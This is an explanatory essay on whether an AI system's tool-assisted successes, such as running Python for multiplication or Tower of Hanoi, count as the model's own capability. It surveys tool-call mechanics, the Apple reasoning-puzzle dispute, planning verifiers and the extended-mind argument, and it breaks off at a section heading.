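# Whether tool-assisted success should count as an AI system's capability

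## Models, tools and what a capability is

A large language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People use such models to answer questions, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Many products built around them can also run code, use a calculator or search the web, which often turns a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers disagree about what has the ability in these cases. Some say the model does, some say the model and its software together do, and some say the question has no answer until the person asking it specifies which ability they mean.

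The model is the trained network alone, which takes in text or images and produces output. A tool is anything outside the model that it can use while working, such as a calculator, a search engine or a code interpreter (a program that runs other programs). The harness, which some engineers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that runs its tools, manages its memory and feeds results back to it. The system is the model, harness and tools together. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the relation as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness", where LLM stands for large language model and "agentic" means able to act. Unaided performance is what a model achieves without external tools, though it may write out intermediate steps. Tool-assisted performance is what the system achieves when the model may use tools.

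### How a tool call works

A language model produces text, and a calculator needs somebody or something to press its keys. The harness fills that gap. In the words of Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from the company that makes the Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". Suppose a user asks a system with a code interpreter for 48,271 × 90,653. The work then goes through five stages:

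1. The harness sends the model the question, together with a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the inputs it accepts.
2. The model writes a structured request instead of an answer. The request names the interpreter and contains a line of Python, a common programming language: `print(48271 * 90653)`.
3. The harness reads the request and hands the line to the interpreter, which runs it and returns 4375910963.
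4. The harness adds that result to the conversation as text and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model continues from the longer text, either with another request or with a final answer, here 4,375,910,963.

OpenAI's equivalent guide, *Function calling*, describes the same five stages. The harness normally returns a tool's result as plain text. The tool descriptions also reach the model as text and take up room in its context (the text that the model can take into account as it writes). The model therefore uses a tool by writing and reading text. A developer can forbid tool calls with a single setting, without changing the model.

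Although the multiplication routine is outside the model, part of what makes tool use work is inside it, because the model has learned to write well-formed requests for the routine. OpenAI presents tool descriptions in a syntax on which it has trained its models. Anthropic reports that it optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact request formats of certain common tools, and that Claude calls these tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job. Its guide gives no figures for the difference.

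A user who sees only the finished reply may be unable to tell whether the model used a tool. Anthropic, for example, runs some tools on its own servers, where one question may trigger several searches or pieces of code before any reply reaches the developer.

### One product, three ways

The same correct answer can come about without the interpreter. In the most demanding case the model writes the ten digits of the product directly after the question, with no working. How often this works depends on the model and on the length of the numbers. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, asked models for the products of four-digit numbers and allowed no written steps. One large model, Qwen3.5-397B, gave the right answer in 90.6 per cent of cases when the prompt opened with ten solved examples. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning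 Failures* (2026) reports that language models quickly begin to fail at arithmetic as the numbers grow, especially in multiplication. It also cites work from 2024 in which models found the first digit of an answer and failed on the last, which is the easier of the two. (The last digit of 48,271 × 90,653 requires only 1 × 3.)

Marking an answer wrong can hide the fact that a model did part of the calculation, as some small models did in a recent study. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five of them on 16,991 multiplication problems, with prompts containing little more than the two numbers and an equals sign, and limited replies to ten tokens. Tokens are the units in which a model reads and writes, such as words, parts of words or, in some models, single digits. Overall accuracy ranged from 25.0 to 60.8 per cent. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, solved 66.6 per cent of problems with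 one- and two-digit numbers but only 26.5 per cent of those with two three-digit numbers. Its wrong answers were off by an average of only 1.1 per cent. On the five-digit example, an error of that size would be about 48 million, so the answer would look plausible but be useless for accounting. When the model got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even in 92.7 per cent of cases, against about 44 per cent by chance. This odd-even pattern was much weaker in two related models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models, so it may be peculiar to one family.

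If a model did produce 4,375,910,963 in one go, that single success would prove little, because the product might have appeared in its training text. A long run of such successes on newly drawn numbers would support the strongest available claim, that the network itself can multiply five-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps.

With room to write, a model can use the method that children learn at school:

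```
48,271 ×      3 =       144,813
48,271 ×     50 =     2,413,550
48,271 ×    600 =    28,962,600
48,271 × 90,000 = 4,344,390,000
          total = 4,375,910,963
```

Each line breaks down further. *Large Language Models and Algorithm Execution* (2026) divides long multiplication into four small tasks for a language model to learn: multiplying one digit by another, adding the carry, picking out a digit from a number, and attaching a digit to the left of a number. For the first line above, 3 × 1 gives 3; 3 × 7 gives 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2; 3 × 2 plus the carry gives 8; and so on to 144,813. No step requires more than knowing the times tables and adding a small carry, but writing out all the steps makes the output long. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models that did little or no written reasoning performed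 very poorly on multiplication, while those that reasoned at length did better but used between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens on one calculation.

If a model reliably gets long multiplication right by writing out the steps, this supports the claim that it can do long multiplication when allowed to write. It gives no reason to expect the same model to get the right answer without writing them out.

The line of Python supports the claim that the system returns correct products of five-digit numbers and would do so for fifty-digit numbers too. It also supports the more modest claim that the model recognised that the question called for multiplication, wrote a correct expression with the right numbers, and reported the result. It doesn't support any prediction about what the model would do without the interpreter. The three cases are hard to tell apart in everyday use because, as Bolton and colleagues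 note, deployed models often use tools for larger calculations.

### Whether written steps are already an aid

Most people would count the long multiplication as the model's own work and the Python as an aid, usually because the network produces every digit in the first case, while Python computes the product in the second. The definition of unaided performance above draws the same line. It could be challenged for counting either too much or too little as the model's own work.

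A language model retains nothing from one use to the next except what is in its input text. The surrounding software therefore stores the four partial products outside the network, in a text that it feeds back to the model. An examiner in mental arithmetic would not allow pencil and paper, and a strict reader could say that written steps are the model's equivalent. However, van Duijn and colleagues describe the context as the working memory of a bare model, and an examiner cannot ask a candidate to do without working memory.

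The pencil comparison is also imperfect because text can evidently help a model without recording any intermediate results, which scrap paper cannot do for a schoolchild. Baherwani and colleagues inserted the same irrelevant filler text before the answer to every question and found that some kinds of filler raised accuracy on four-digit products. The reason is uncertain, since filler changes both how much computing a network does and how it distributes its attention.

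The border can also be drawn more narrowly, so that only the network counts as the model. The network takes in a list of tokens and scores every token that might come next. Separate software splits the user's question into tokens, uses the scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If so, even the answer given in one go depended on outside help for each of its ten digits.

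### Language models and "LLM-equipped software tools"

One response is to use different names for language models and the products built on them. In *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott separates "vanilla" language models, which only predict the next token, from products in which such a model is one component among several. One of his reasons is practical. Somebody who wants an AI maths tutor has to know whether the reliable arithmetic in a published result came from a language model alone or from one with a calculator attached, because only one of them would work. In his view, reporting such a result as "LLMs can do X" is under-specified at best and misleading at worst.

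The theoretical reason for separating a model from its tools is that they can change what a success is evidence for. Psychologists debate how far exposure to language alone can give rise to theory of mind, the ability to represent what other people believe and want. If a model trained only to predict text behaves as though it had that ability, the result supports the view that language is enough. The result doesn't support that view if the behaviour appears only after engineers add a separate memory module, so calling both systems "LLMs" would hide a difference that matters to the debate.

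Trott cites the computational linguist Tal Linzen, who had earlier objected on Twitter to "terminological creep". Linzen wanted scientists to keep a clear definition of a language model, for example one trained only by self-supervision, which means predicting parts of a text from other parts. Once engineers combine such a model with a Python interpreter, he wrote, "it's no longer an LLM", even if it looks like one to a programmer who uses it through OpenAI's interface.

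Linzen's objection concerns what systems are called and leaves open whether the combined system can multiply. Trott, too, says he intends no criticism of either kind of system. Linzen's suggested definition is also stricter than it first appears. Companies train most commercial models further after the initial stage of text prediction, and this training includes practice in writing tool requests. The practice changes the network rather than the software around it, but a model that has had it would fall outside the definition even before anyone connected an interpreter.

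The new name also leaves unclear how much the "software tool" includes. Trott asks whether all of Python belongs to a system that can call it or is part of the system's surroundings. He connects this question with Otto's notebook, a philosophical case about a man whose notebook stands in for his memory. He suggests listing the components that contributed to a particular behaviour. For a web search, these would be the model, the calls it made and at least the pages it opened. For the multiplication, they would be the model, the harness and the part of Python that multiplies whole numbers. Such a list is more exact than "the AI", but it does not determine when a component, or the whole set, has an ability.

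### What it is to have a capability

Performance is what a model or person does on a given occasion, under given conditions. A capability is what they can do, and they may have it even when they perform badly. Cognitive scientists have distinguished "performance" from "competence" since the 1960s. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a child who fails a test about other people's false beliefs because the wording of the question confused her. Similarly, a model limited to ten tokens of output cannot write out the steps of a long multiplication. Its score under that limit shows how well it answers in one go, but is a poor measure of what it could do with more tokens.

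A system can also perform well without having the capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin imagine a man, Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake because he has already seen every one of them with its label. He can recognise those vases, but his record is no reason to trust him to authenticate a new one.

Their own account adapts an old philosophical idea, the conditional analysis of ability, on which a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Applied to models, this means that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across a range of test questions whenever it "tries" to do X. The background conditions are everything about the test apart from the model, such as the wording of the prompt. The reliability requirement excludes lucky guesses. The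 reference to trying excludes Kevin's kind of success and prevents a refusal from counting as an inability.

By "trying" to do X, Harding and Sharadin mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at X, which doesn't require will or intention. Under their test, the output should change when the question changes in a way that matters to X, and otherwise stay the same. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The reply is correct by coincidence. Asked for 24 + 34, the model will still answer 57, which shows that it was not adding.

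For the running example, the test would be to replace 48,271 with 48,272 and check that the answer changes, then replace "times" with "multiplied by" and check that it stays the same. The model can count as trying even if its output is wrong. The near misses that Bolton and colleagues recorded look like such attempts. The answers were the right size, and one model's were usually odd or even when they should have been, which is hard to explain unless the network was doing something directed at multiplication. On the conditional analysis, these models try to multiply but cannot do it reliably, which is a more exact description than a percentage of correct answers.

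The paper that proposes the test lists several limits. The test looks only at behaviour, so it cannot distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs in all conditions. Some questions cannot be changed in a way that clearly keeps the task the same. Researchers may also need to look inside the network to find the best explanation of an output. The conditional faces a familiar counterexample. If a company trained a model so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt could ever get it to try to produce any, it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, borrowed from work on human ability, which requires that some action be practically available to the model such that it would bring about X by trying to do that action.

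### Where tools fit in the analysis

Harding and Sharadin count only the network's core function as the model. They treat everything else as background conditions, including any external system that executes code the model has written. The question about tools is then which background conditions to hold fixed. A model that gets five-digit products wrong without an interpreter or written working cannot multiply five-digit numbers under those conditions. It perhaps can when it is allowed to write out its working, and it reliably produces the right number when an interpreter is added.

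Read literally, the definition allows tool-assisted success to count, because it requires success in only *some* set of conditions, and a working interpreter is one such set. The repair for the hate-speech case makes the definition even more permissive, since writing a line of Python is an action practically available to a model and brings about the product. Harding and Sharadin do guard against rigged conditions, such as a prompt that contains the answer, by asking whether the model was trying to do X or merely repeating what it had received. But the Python answer passes their test, because it changes with the numbers and not with the wording.

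An experimenter could test this further by having the harness return a false result, such as 4,375,910,964. A model that repeated the number would look more like a reporter of the interpreter's output than a multiplier, while an objection would make it look less like a reporter. However, this experiment changes the background conditions, whereas the test as stated changes only the question.

Harding and Sharadin say that chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason in writing before it answers, does not change whether the model tries but raises the chance that it succeeds when it does. The same is true of the Python interpreter. Anyone who accepts the written reasoning as the model's own but rejects the Python needs a reason that the conditional analysis does not provide, such as that an ability belongs to whatever does the computing.

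Harding and Sharadin regard the boundary of a model as largely a matter of convention, and propose that a feature which stays the same across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. A code interpreter does not qualify as long as developers can switch it off. They also distinguish a generic ability from one that is specific to a deployment, meaning the setting in which people use the model. A model behind a perfect content filter has the generic ability to write something harmful but lacks that ability in deployment. A model with an interpreter is the reverse case, because the system multiplies perfectly in deployment while the network inside it has no generic ability to multiply. The remaining dispute is whether "capability" should refer to what the system can do in deployment or to what the network can do generically.

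There are five common positions in that dispute. Many sceptics of machine understanding count only unaided success, arguing that a calculator's answer doesn't show what the network has understood. Defenders of the extended mind credit the whole system, because they think a component's role matters more than whether it is inside the model. People who assess AI for dangerous capabilities include tools and other affordances (the resources and means of action available to a system, such as internet access), because anyone misusing the system would have them too. A fourth group holds that choosing when to call a tool, what input to give it and whether to trust its output is itself an ability of the model. Measurement specialists tend to answer that it depends on the test, and would exclude a code interpreter from an arithmetic exam but allow it in a bookkeeping exam.

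## The view that only unaided success shows understanding

An examiner who asks a candidate to multiply 48,271 by 90,653 already knows the answer and wants to learn something about the candidate. If a Python interpreter does the multiplication, the answer is evidence about Python instead. Sceptics of machine understanding conclude that a correct answer is evidence of understanding only to the extent that the model's own processing produced it. They add that a tool can hide a failure without fixing it. A model that could not multiply before it had the interpreter still cannot, but its score no longer shows this.

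Many sceptics also hold that a model which fails unaided does not understand the task. This claim is stronger than their claim about tools and needs separate evidence. Much of the debate since June 2025 has been about whether a study from Apple provided that evidence.

### Apple's four puzzles

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which companies train to write out long working before they answer. Published maths problems may already be in a model's training text, so the team used puzzles that it could enlarge one step at a time while the rules stayed the same:

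- Tower of Hanoi: a stack of disks, largest at the bottom, must move from the first of three pegs to the third. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may lie on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: a row of red checkers and a row of blue ones, with one empty space between them, must change places. A checker may slide forward into the space or jump over one checker of the other colour.
- River Crossing: actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
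- Blocks World: stacks of blocks must reach a given arrangement, and only the top block of a stack may move.

The models had no tools and had to list every move. A simulator carried out the moves in order, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could output up to 64,000 tokens. The team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3.

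Tower of Hanoi became the centre of the dispute because its solutions get longer so quickly as disks are added. The largest disk can move only when all the others are on the spare peg. Solving the puzzle with n disks therefore means moving the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moving the largest disk once, and moving the smaller disks again, on top of it. If M(n) is the smallest number of moves, then M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes 1 move, two take 3 and three take 7. In general, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1, so ten disks take 1,023 moves.

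The same reasoning gives a very short program:

```
def hanoi(n, source, target, spare):
    if n == 0:
        return
    hanoi(n - 1, source, spare, target)
    print("disk", n, "from", source, "to", target)
    hanoi(n - 1, spare, target, source)

hanoi(10, "A", "C", "B")
```

Python prints all 1,023 moves almost at once. Changing the 10 to 20 produces 1,048,575 moves from a program of the same length. A person or model can state a complete solution in seven lines and still have a very long list of moves to write out.

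### Where the models failed

On the smallest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero beyond a certain size. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 18.2 per cent of attempts with eight disks and none with nine. The first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model also wrote less reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left.

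Solution length alone did not predict failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11, and could go wrong as early as the fourth move. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had seen few of them. Even when the prompt included the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, the models collapsed at about the same number of disks.

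In an appendix that answers critics, Shojaee and colleagues explain why they allowed no tools. They argue that programs for these puzzles probably exist in the training data, so producing one would be no evidence that a model grasps the rules or can carry out a long series of steps. They compare the models to a student who objects to integrating by hand because software can do it, and cite the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules he does not understand. In their view, tools make AI systems more helpful and raise their scores but do not improve their reasoning. They make an exception for problems with no known program, where the model would have to work one out. This concession is important because it means they reject the Hanoi program as much for its familiarity as for its use of an interpreter.

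### Output limits and an impossible river

Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days, arguing that the study had mistaken limits on output for limits on reasoning. Lawsen credits Anthropic's model Claude Opus with most of the writing, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that the reply began as a joke and contained mathematical errors. Readers can still check its main objections without relying on its author.

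At about ten tokens a move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room to list the moves for at most 12 disks. The original study went up to 20. Shojaee and colleagues accepted this point and removed everything above 12 disks from their revised text. But the final list for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain why the models began to fail there. Lawsen suggests that they stopped early by choice, and cites one whose output ended with a remark that the pattern continued. That fits poorly with the failures Apple's simulator recorded, which were illegal moves rather than missing ones.

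In the replication *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the last one had reached. No single reply came near the output limit, yet the model still began to fail at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks. They mostly kept to the rules but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

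Lawsen's other objection was more damaging. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, and the original study had counted these impossible puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues removed them, but pointed out that the models they had tested already failed with three pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, had little difficulty with three pairs when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues restricted the test to solvable puzzles. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three.

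The puzzle with 100 pairs is easier than its size suggests, because one simple rule solves it. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and that pair then takes the next pair over, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. Repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings. With five pairs and a boat that holds three people, the solution is much shorter, but very few sequences of crossings are safe, and the model has to search for one. Therefore, neither the number of moves nor the number of people is a good measure of how much thinking a puzzle requires.

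### The same puzzles with Python

Lawsen also changed the question so that models had to state a procedure instead of carrying it out. He asked for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and the models he tried answered with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials to give reliable percentages. Under the definitions used here, this was unaided performance, because the models wrote the program as their answer and had no interpreter to run it.

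Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn’t an Illusion*, added the interpreter. They gave Apple's puzzles to DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and two versions of Qwen 3, five times at each size, and compared several arrangements. In one, the model listed the moves itself. In another it wrote Python-like code and then traced through that code itself, line by line. In a third it wrote a program and a real interpreter ran it. DeepSeek-R1's successes on Tower of Hanoi were as follows:

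| Disks | Fewest moves | Model lists the moves | Model traces its own code | Python runs the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | 31 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 7 | 127 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 9 | 511 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The comparison at 13 disks is unfair because the full list would exceed DeepSeek-R1's output limit. At nine disks the list would fit easily, but the model still failed without Python. A scratchpad that let the models spread their answer across up to five replies did not help at nine disks either.

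Song and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have a real advantage that tools bring out. Their Blocks World results support this, because both reasoning models wrote programs that worked every time, while the ordinary versions succeeded only once or twice in five attempts. Their Hanoi results support the sceptics equally well. When the models listed the moves themselves, Qwen 3 solved five disks only once in five attempts, while DeepSeek-R1 solved them every time. With Python, all four models had perfect scores at every size, which hid the difference that remained between the weaker model and the stronger one.

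Code did not help on Checker Jumping, where all four models scored zero at every size, with or without Python. With three checkers of each colour, the puzzle has only 140 possible arrangements, and a simple program could search them all, so the fault must lie in the programs the models wrote or in how the experiment ran or marked them. DeepSeek-R1's reported success on River Crossing is also doubtful. With Python, it supposedly solved the puzzle in four of five attempts at every size up to 13 pairs, but Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, and puzzles with more than five pairs have no solution with a boat for three.

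The Hanoi runs counter an argument in Apple's appendix, where Shojaee and colleagues ask how a model that cannot reliably carry out a series of steps could be expected to write complex code. Qwen 3 could not reliably carry out 31 steps, but it wrote a correct program for a puzzle requiring 8,191. But the program is a common exercise for beginners, so the example does not show that the model could write one for an unfamiliar puzzle.

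### Marcus and neurosymbolic AI

Marcus accepts that models can solve some of the puzzles with code and calls this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI". Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks, which learn patterns from examples, with symbolic methods such as logic and programming languages, which follow explicit rules. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus argues that the network could not solve the puzzles reliably alone but could with code, and that because code is symbolic, the result supports those who said networks would need symbols. He develops the theme in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, whose title refers to models from OpenAI and xAI.

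Marcus thus gives the combination of language model and tool a good deal of credit for tool-assisted success. But he denies that this success shows whether the language model understands Tower of Hanoi, and he makes the same comparison with an integration exam as Apple's team. He says that retrieving the right code helps less when problems are new or surroundings change, and that nobody has yet made the combination reliable and general. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Vaishak Belle and Marcus argue more broadly against the hypothesis that larger networks and more data will be enough.

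Other prominent researchers reject the programme. Scientific American quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, as saying that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". He bases this on his "bitter lesson", that general methods that use more computing power have tended to beat methods that build in human knowledge. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. The Hanoi result does not settle this disagreement. Python is symbolic, but the network itself wrote the code specific to the puzzle. Someone who shares Sutton's view could regard the interpreter as one more general-purpose way to use computing power. Marcus's claim that the successful system was no longer a language model alone is better supported.

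### Who guarantees a correct plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, who researches automated planning at Arizona State University, divides the credit more exactly. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), he and his colleagues describe a system in which a language model proposes a plan and separate programs called critics check it. For Blocks World, a critic would simulate each move, confirm that it is legal and compare the final arrangement with the goal. If the plan fails, the harness returns the errors the critics found to the model, which tries again. The system outputs only plans that pass.

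The guarantee that the system's plans are correct comes entirely from the verifier, which, if sound, never accepts an incorrect plan. A program that proposed moves at random would have the same guarantee, though it might run for years without producing a plan. The language model makes success likely within a reasonable time. In Kambhampati's account, the model is a source of good guesses, and it is a mistake to infer from the reliability of the whole system that the model can plan.

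Experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4 show what the model and the verifier each contribute. Together they solved 82 per cent of Blocks World problems within 15 rounds of feedback, but only about 10 per cent of a disguised version with the same logic and misleading names for the actions. The verifier was equally sound in both cases, so the drop came from the model's guesses, which evidently depended on familiar words. These figures are for a model from 2023, and Shojaee and colleagues note that later work found much better planning in OpenAI's reasoning model o1. The argument about the guarantee would still apply to a model that guesses better.

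Apple's simulator was such a verifier, but it checked the moves only after the model had finished. If the harness had returned each illegal move for correction, the scores would probably have been higher, and Kambhampati would have credited part of the improvement to the simulator.

### Capability contortions

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and many co-authors, including Marcus, extend the charge beyond code and verifiers. They define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divide this into ten broad abilities taken from a psychological theory of human intelligence. An AI system can score very unevenly across the ten. When a strength in one area is used to make up for a serious weakness in another, they call this "capability contortions" and warn that it can give a false impression of general ability.

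In their leading example, which involves no external tool, developers put months of notes into a model's context so that it appears to remember earlier work, although the network has stored none of it. A large working memory makes up for missing long-term memory. They also give the example of web search used in place of recall. These contortions are inefficient and can stop working, for instance when the notes no longer fit or the model fails to pick out what matters in them.

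On this view, an interpreter that prints Tower of Hanoi moves makes up for a model's poor ability to keep track of a long procedure, so the right answer can hide a weakness. *From Proof to Program* (2025) similarly found flawed reasoning behind correct answers from models with a code interpreter. This objection is persuasive when the aim is to list a model's abilities, but less so when the aim is to find out whether a job will get done, because then the weakness matters only if the tool fails to make up for it. The objection also depends on the human list of abilities being the right one for machines. A system that never forgets its files may lack human long-term memory without being worse at the work people need it for.

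### From failing to not understanding

None of this shows that a model which fails unaided lacks understanding. People can understand a task and still fail at it. Tower of Hanoi, for example, has a simple rule: move the smallest disk on every other turn, always in the same direction around the pegs, and on the turns between make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. Someone who could explain why this works might still lose their place during the 17 minutes that ten disks take at one move a second, and most people would call that a slip.

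Occasional slips can make a solver's score collapse on larger puzzles even if its grasp of the puzzle stays the same. Suppose a solver gets each move right 99 per cent of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of moves, which is 73 per cent for five disks, 8 per cent for eight and about 0.003 per cent for ten. Lawsen gives a similar calculation for tokens, although he thinks it ignores a model's ability to adapt.

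A steady rate of random slips does not explain everything Apple found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. When Apple's team removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, its accuracy still collapsed. The problem was at least partly systematic, and it got worse in larger puzzles even over the same number of moves.

The experiment in which the algorithm did not help is harder to interpret than Shojaee and colleagues suggest. They treat it as a sign of a deeper limitation, since following a method should be easier than finding one. But if the models already knew the method, as their success in writing the program suggests, being told it would add little, and their difficulty would lie in carrying it out. The team repeated the test with Checker Jumping, where the models were less likely to know a solution. But the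 algorithm it supplied was a trial-and-error search that backed up from dead ends, so the models still had to do the searching.

In *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, Marcus responds to the comparison with people by saying that people often fail for lack of memory, and that language models, with gigabytes of it, should not have the same excuse. He adds that we built computers to do repetitive calculation without errors. It is reasonable to expect both things of a machine that people mean to rely on, but they concern reliability, and a person who understands perfectly can still be unreliable. The gigabytes are also less useful than they sound, because they largely hold the network's fixed weights (the numbers it learned in training), while the working record of a puzzle has to fit in the context as text.

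Failure on a short problem is better evidence that a model lacks understanding than failure on a long one, because there are fewer chances for slips. Failing to get three pairs across a river in 11 moves therefore supported the sceptics more strongly than failing a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes a thousand, but Gemini 2.5 Pro overturned the river result within months. The sizes at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 failed are out of date, so eight disks can't be taken as the limit of current models.

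Models still struggled with long procedures in 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine kinds of puzzle and newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. It describes small errors that compound as disks are added, and a sharp collapse in performance once a solution requires more steps than a model can track. Limits on output length explain these models' failures less well. GPT-5 Pro's 400,000-token context could hold the moves for 15 disks at Lawsen's ten tokens a move, if nothing else took up the space.

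*LEAD* (2026) comes closer to testing understanding. Its experiments use Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping without external tools, and the prompt supplies the best strategy so the model doesn't have to discover it. The model must write each move together with the resulting position, which lets the experimenters distinguish a badly chosen move from a good move whose result the model recorded wrongly. In one arrangement, the model makes each move in a fresh prompt that gives the current position but not the earlier moves. Bad choices under these conditions would be better evidence for the sceptics than a low score on ten disks. If the model chose well but recorded the results wrongly, its errors would look more like clerical mistakes than a lack of understanding.

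## The view that the whole system deserves the credit

Sceptics of machine understanding count only what happens inside the network, so they give it no credit for what Python works out. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers rejected a similar boundary for humans, the skull. They argued that a process can be part of someone's thinking wherever it happens, as long as it plays the right role. Their argument offers a reason to credit tool-assisted success to the whole system.

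### Tetris and the parity principle

In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can imagine how a shape would look after a quarter turn, or press a button that turns it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio put the imagined turn at about 1,000 milliseconds and the button at about 300, including the time it takes to select the button. Players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit, and not only to move it into place. Clark and Chalmers add an imaginary player whose brain implant turns shapes as fast as the computer does. Their argument then runs as follows:

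1. The implant's rotations would be part of the player's thinking.
2. The button and the computer do the same job as the implant.
3. The only difference left is that the computer is outside the head, and nobody can appeal to that without assuming the very thing in dispute.
4. So the computer's rotations are part of the player's thinking too.

The general rule behind this is the parity principle. If something in the world does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head, it is part of the thinking. In his foreword to Clark's *Supersizing the Mind*, Chalmers traces both the Tetris comparison and the principle to a draft that Clark gave him in 1995.

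We can apply the principle to 48,271 × 90,653 by imagining a network with an exact multiplication routine in its weights. Most people would say that this network can multiply. A sceptic who denies that a model with a Python interpreter can multiply needs a reason other than the routine's location. The sceptic might reply that the network would have learned its routine, whereas programmers wrote Python's. But surgeons installed the player's implant, and the player never learned to do what it does, so anyone who gives this reason should also reject step 1.

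### Otto and Inga

The essay's best-known example is about memory. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he takes everywhere. He hears of the same exhibition, looks up the address and goes to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue:

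1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind.
2. What makes a piece of information a belief is the part it plays in guiding what a person does.
3. The entry in the notebook plays that part for Otto, as Inga's memory does for her.
4. The remaining differences are superficial. Somebody could steal Otto's notebook, but Inga could get too drunk to remember. Otto has to read his entry, but a memory that appeared as text before Inga's eyes would still be a memory.
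5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, and part of that belief was in the notebook.

They then imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook wrongly gives 51st Street, so he walks there. If the two men have different beliefs, the difference can't be in their heads.

Not every written record would count. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

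- Constant availability: Otto always has the notebook, and rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- Easy access: he can get the information without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement: he accepts what he reads without checking it.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, which is why it is in the notebook.

They are less sure about past endorsement than about the other three, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them.

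The philosopher Brie Gertler points out that the two examples support different claims. The Tetris example is meant to show that outside devices can be part of how somebody processes information, and a calculator that its owner always wears would be another case. The Otto example is meant to show that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. A code interpreter bears on the first claim, since it calculates a product that nobody has written down, while a store of documents bears on the second.

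However, a system has a capability even before anyone asks it a question, just as Inga has her belief while she is thinking about something else. Borrowing a calculator for an afternoon doesn't give someone a lasting ability to multiply large numbers. Constant availability and easy access therefore also matter in deciding whether an interpreter's successes count as something the system can do.

### Whose mind is extended

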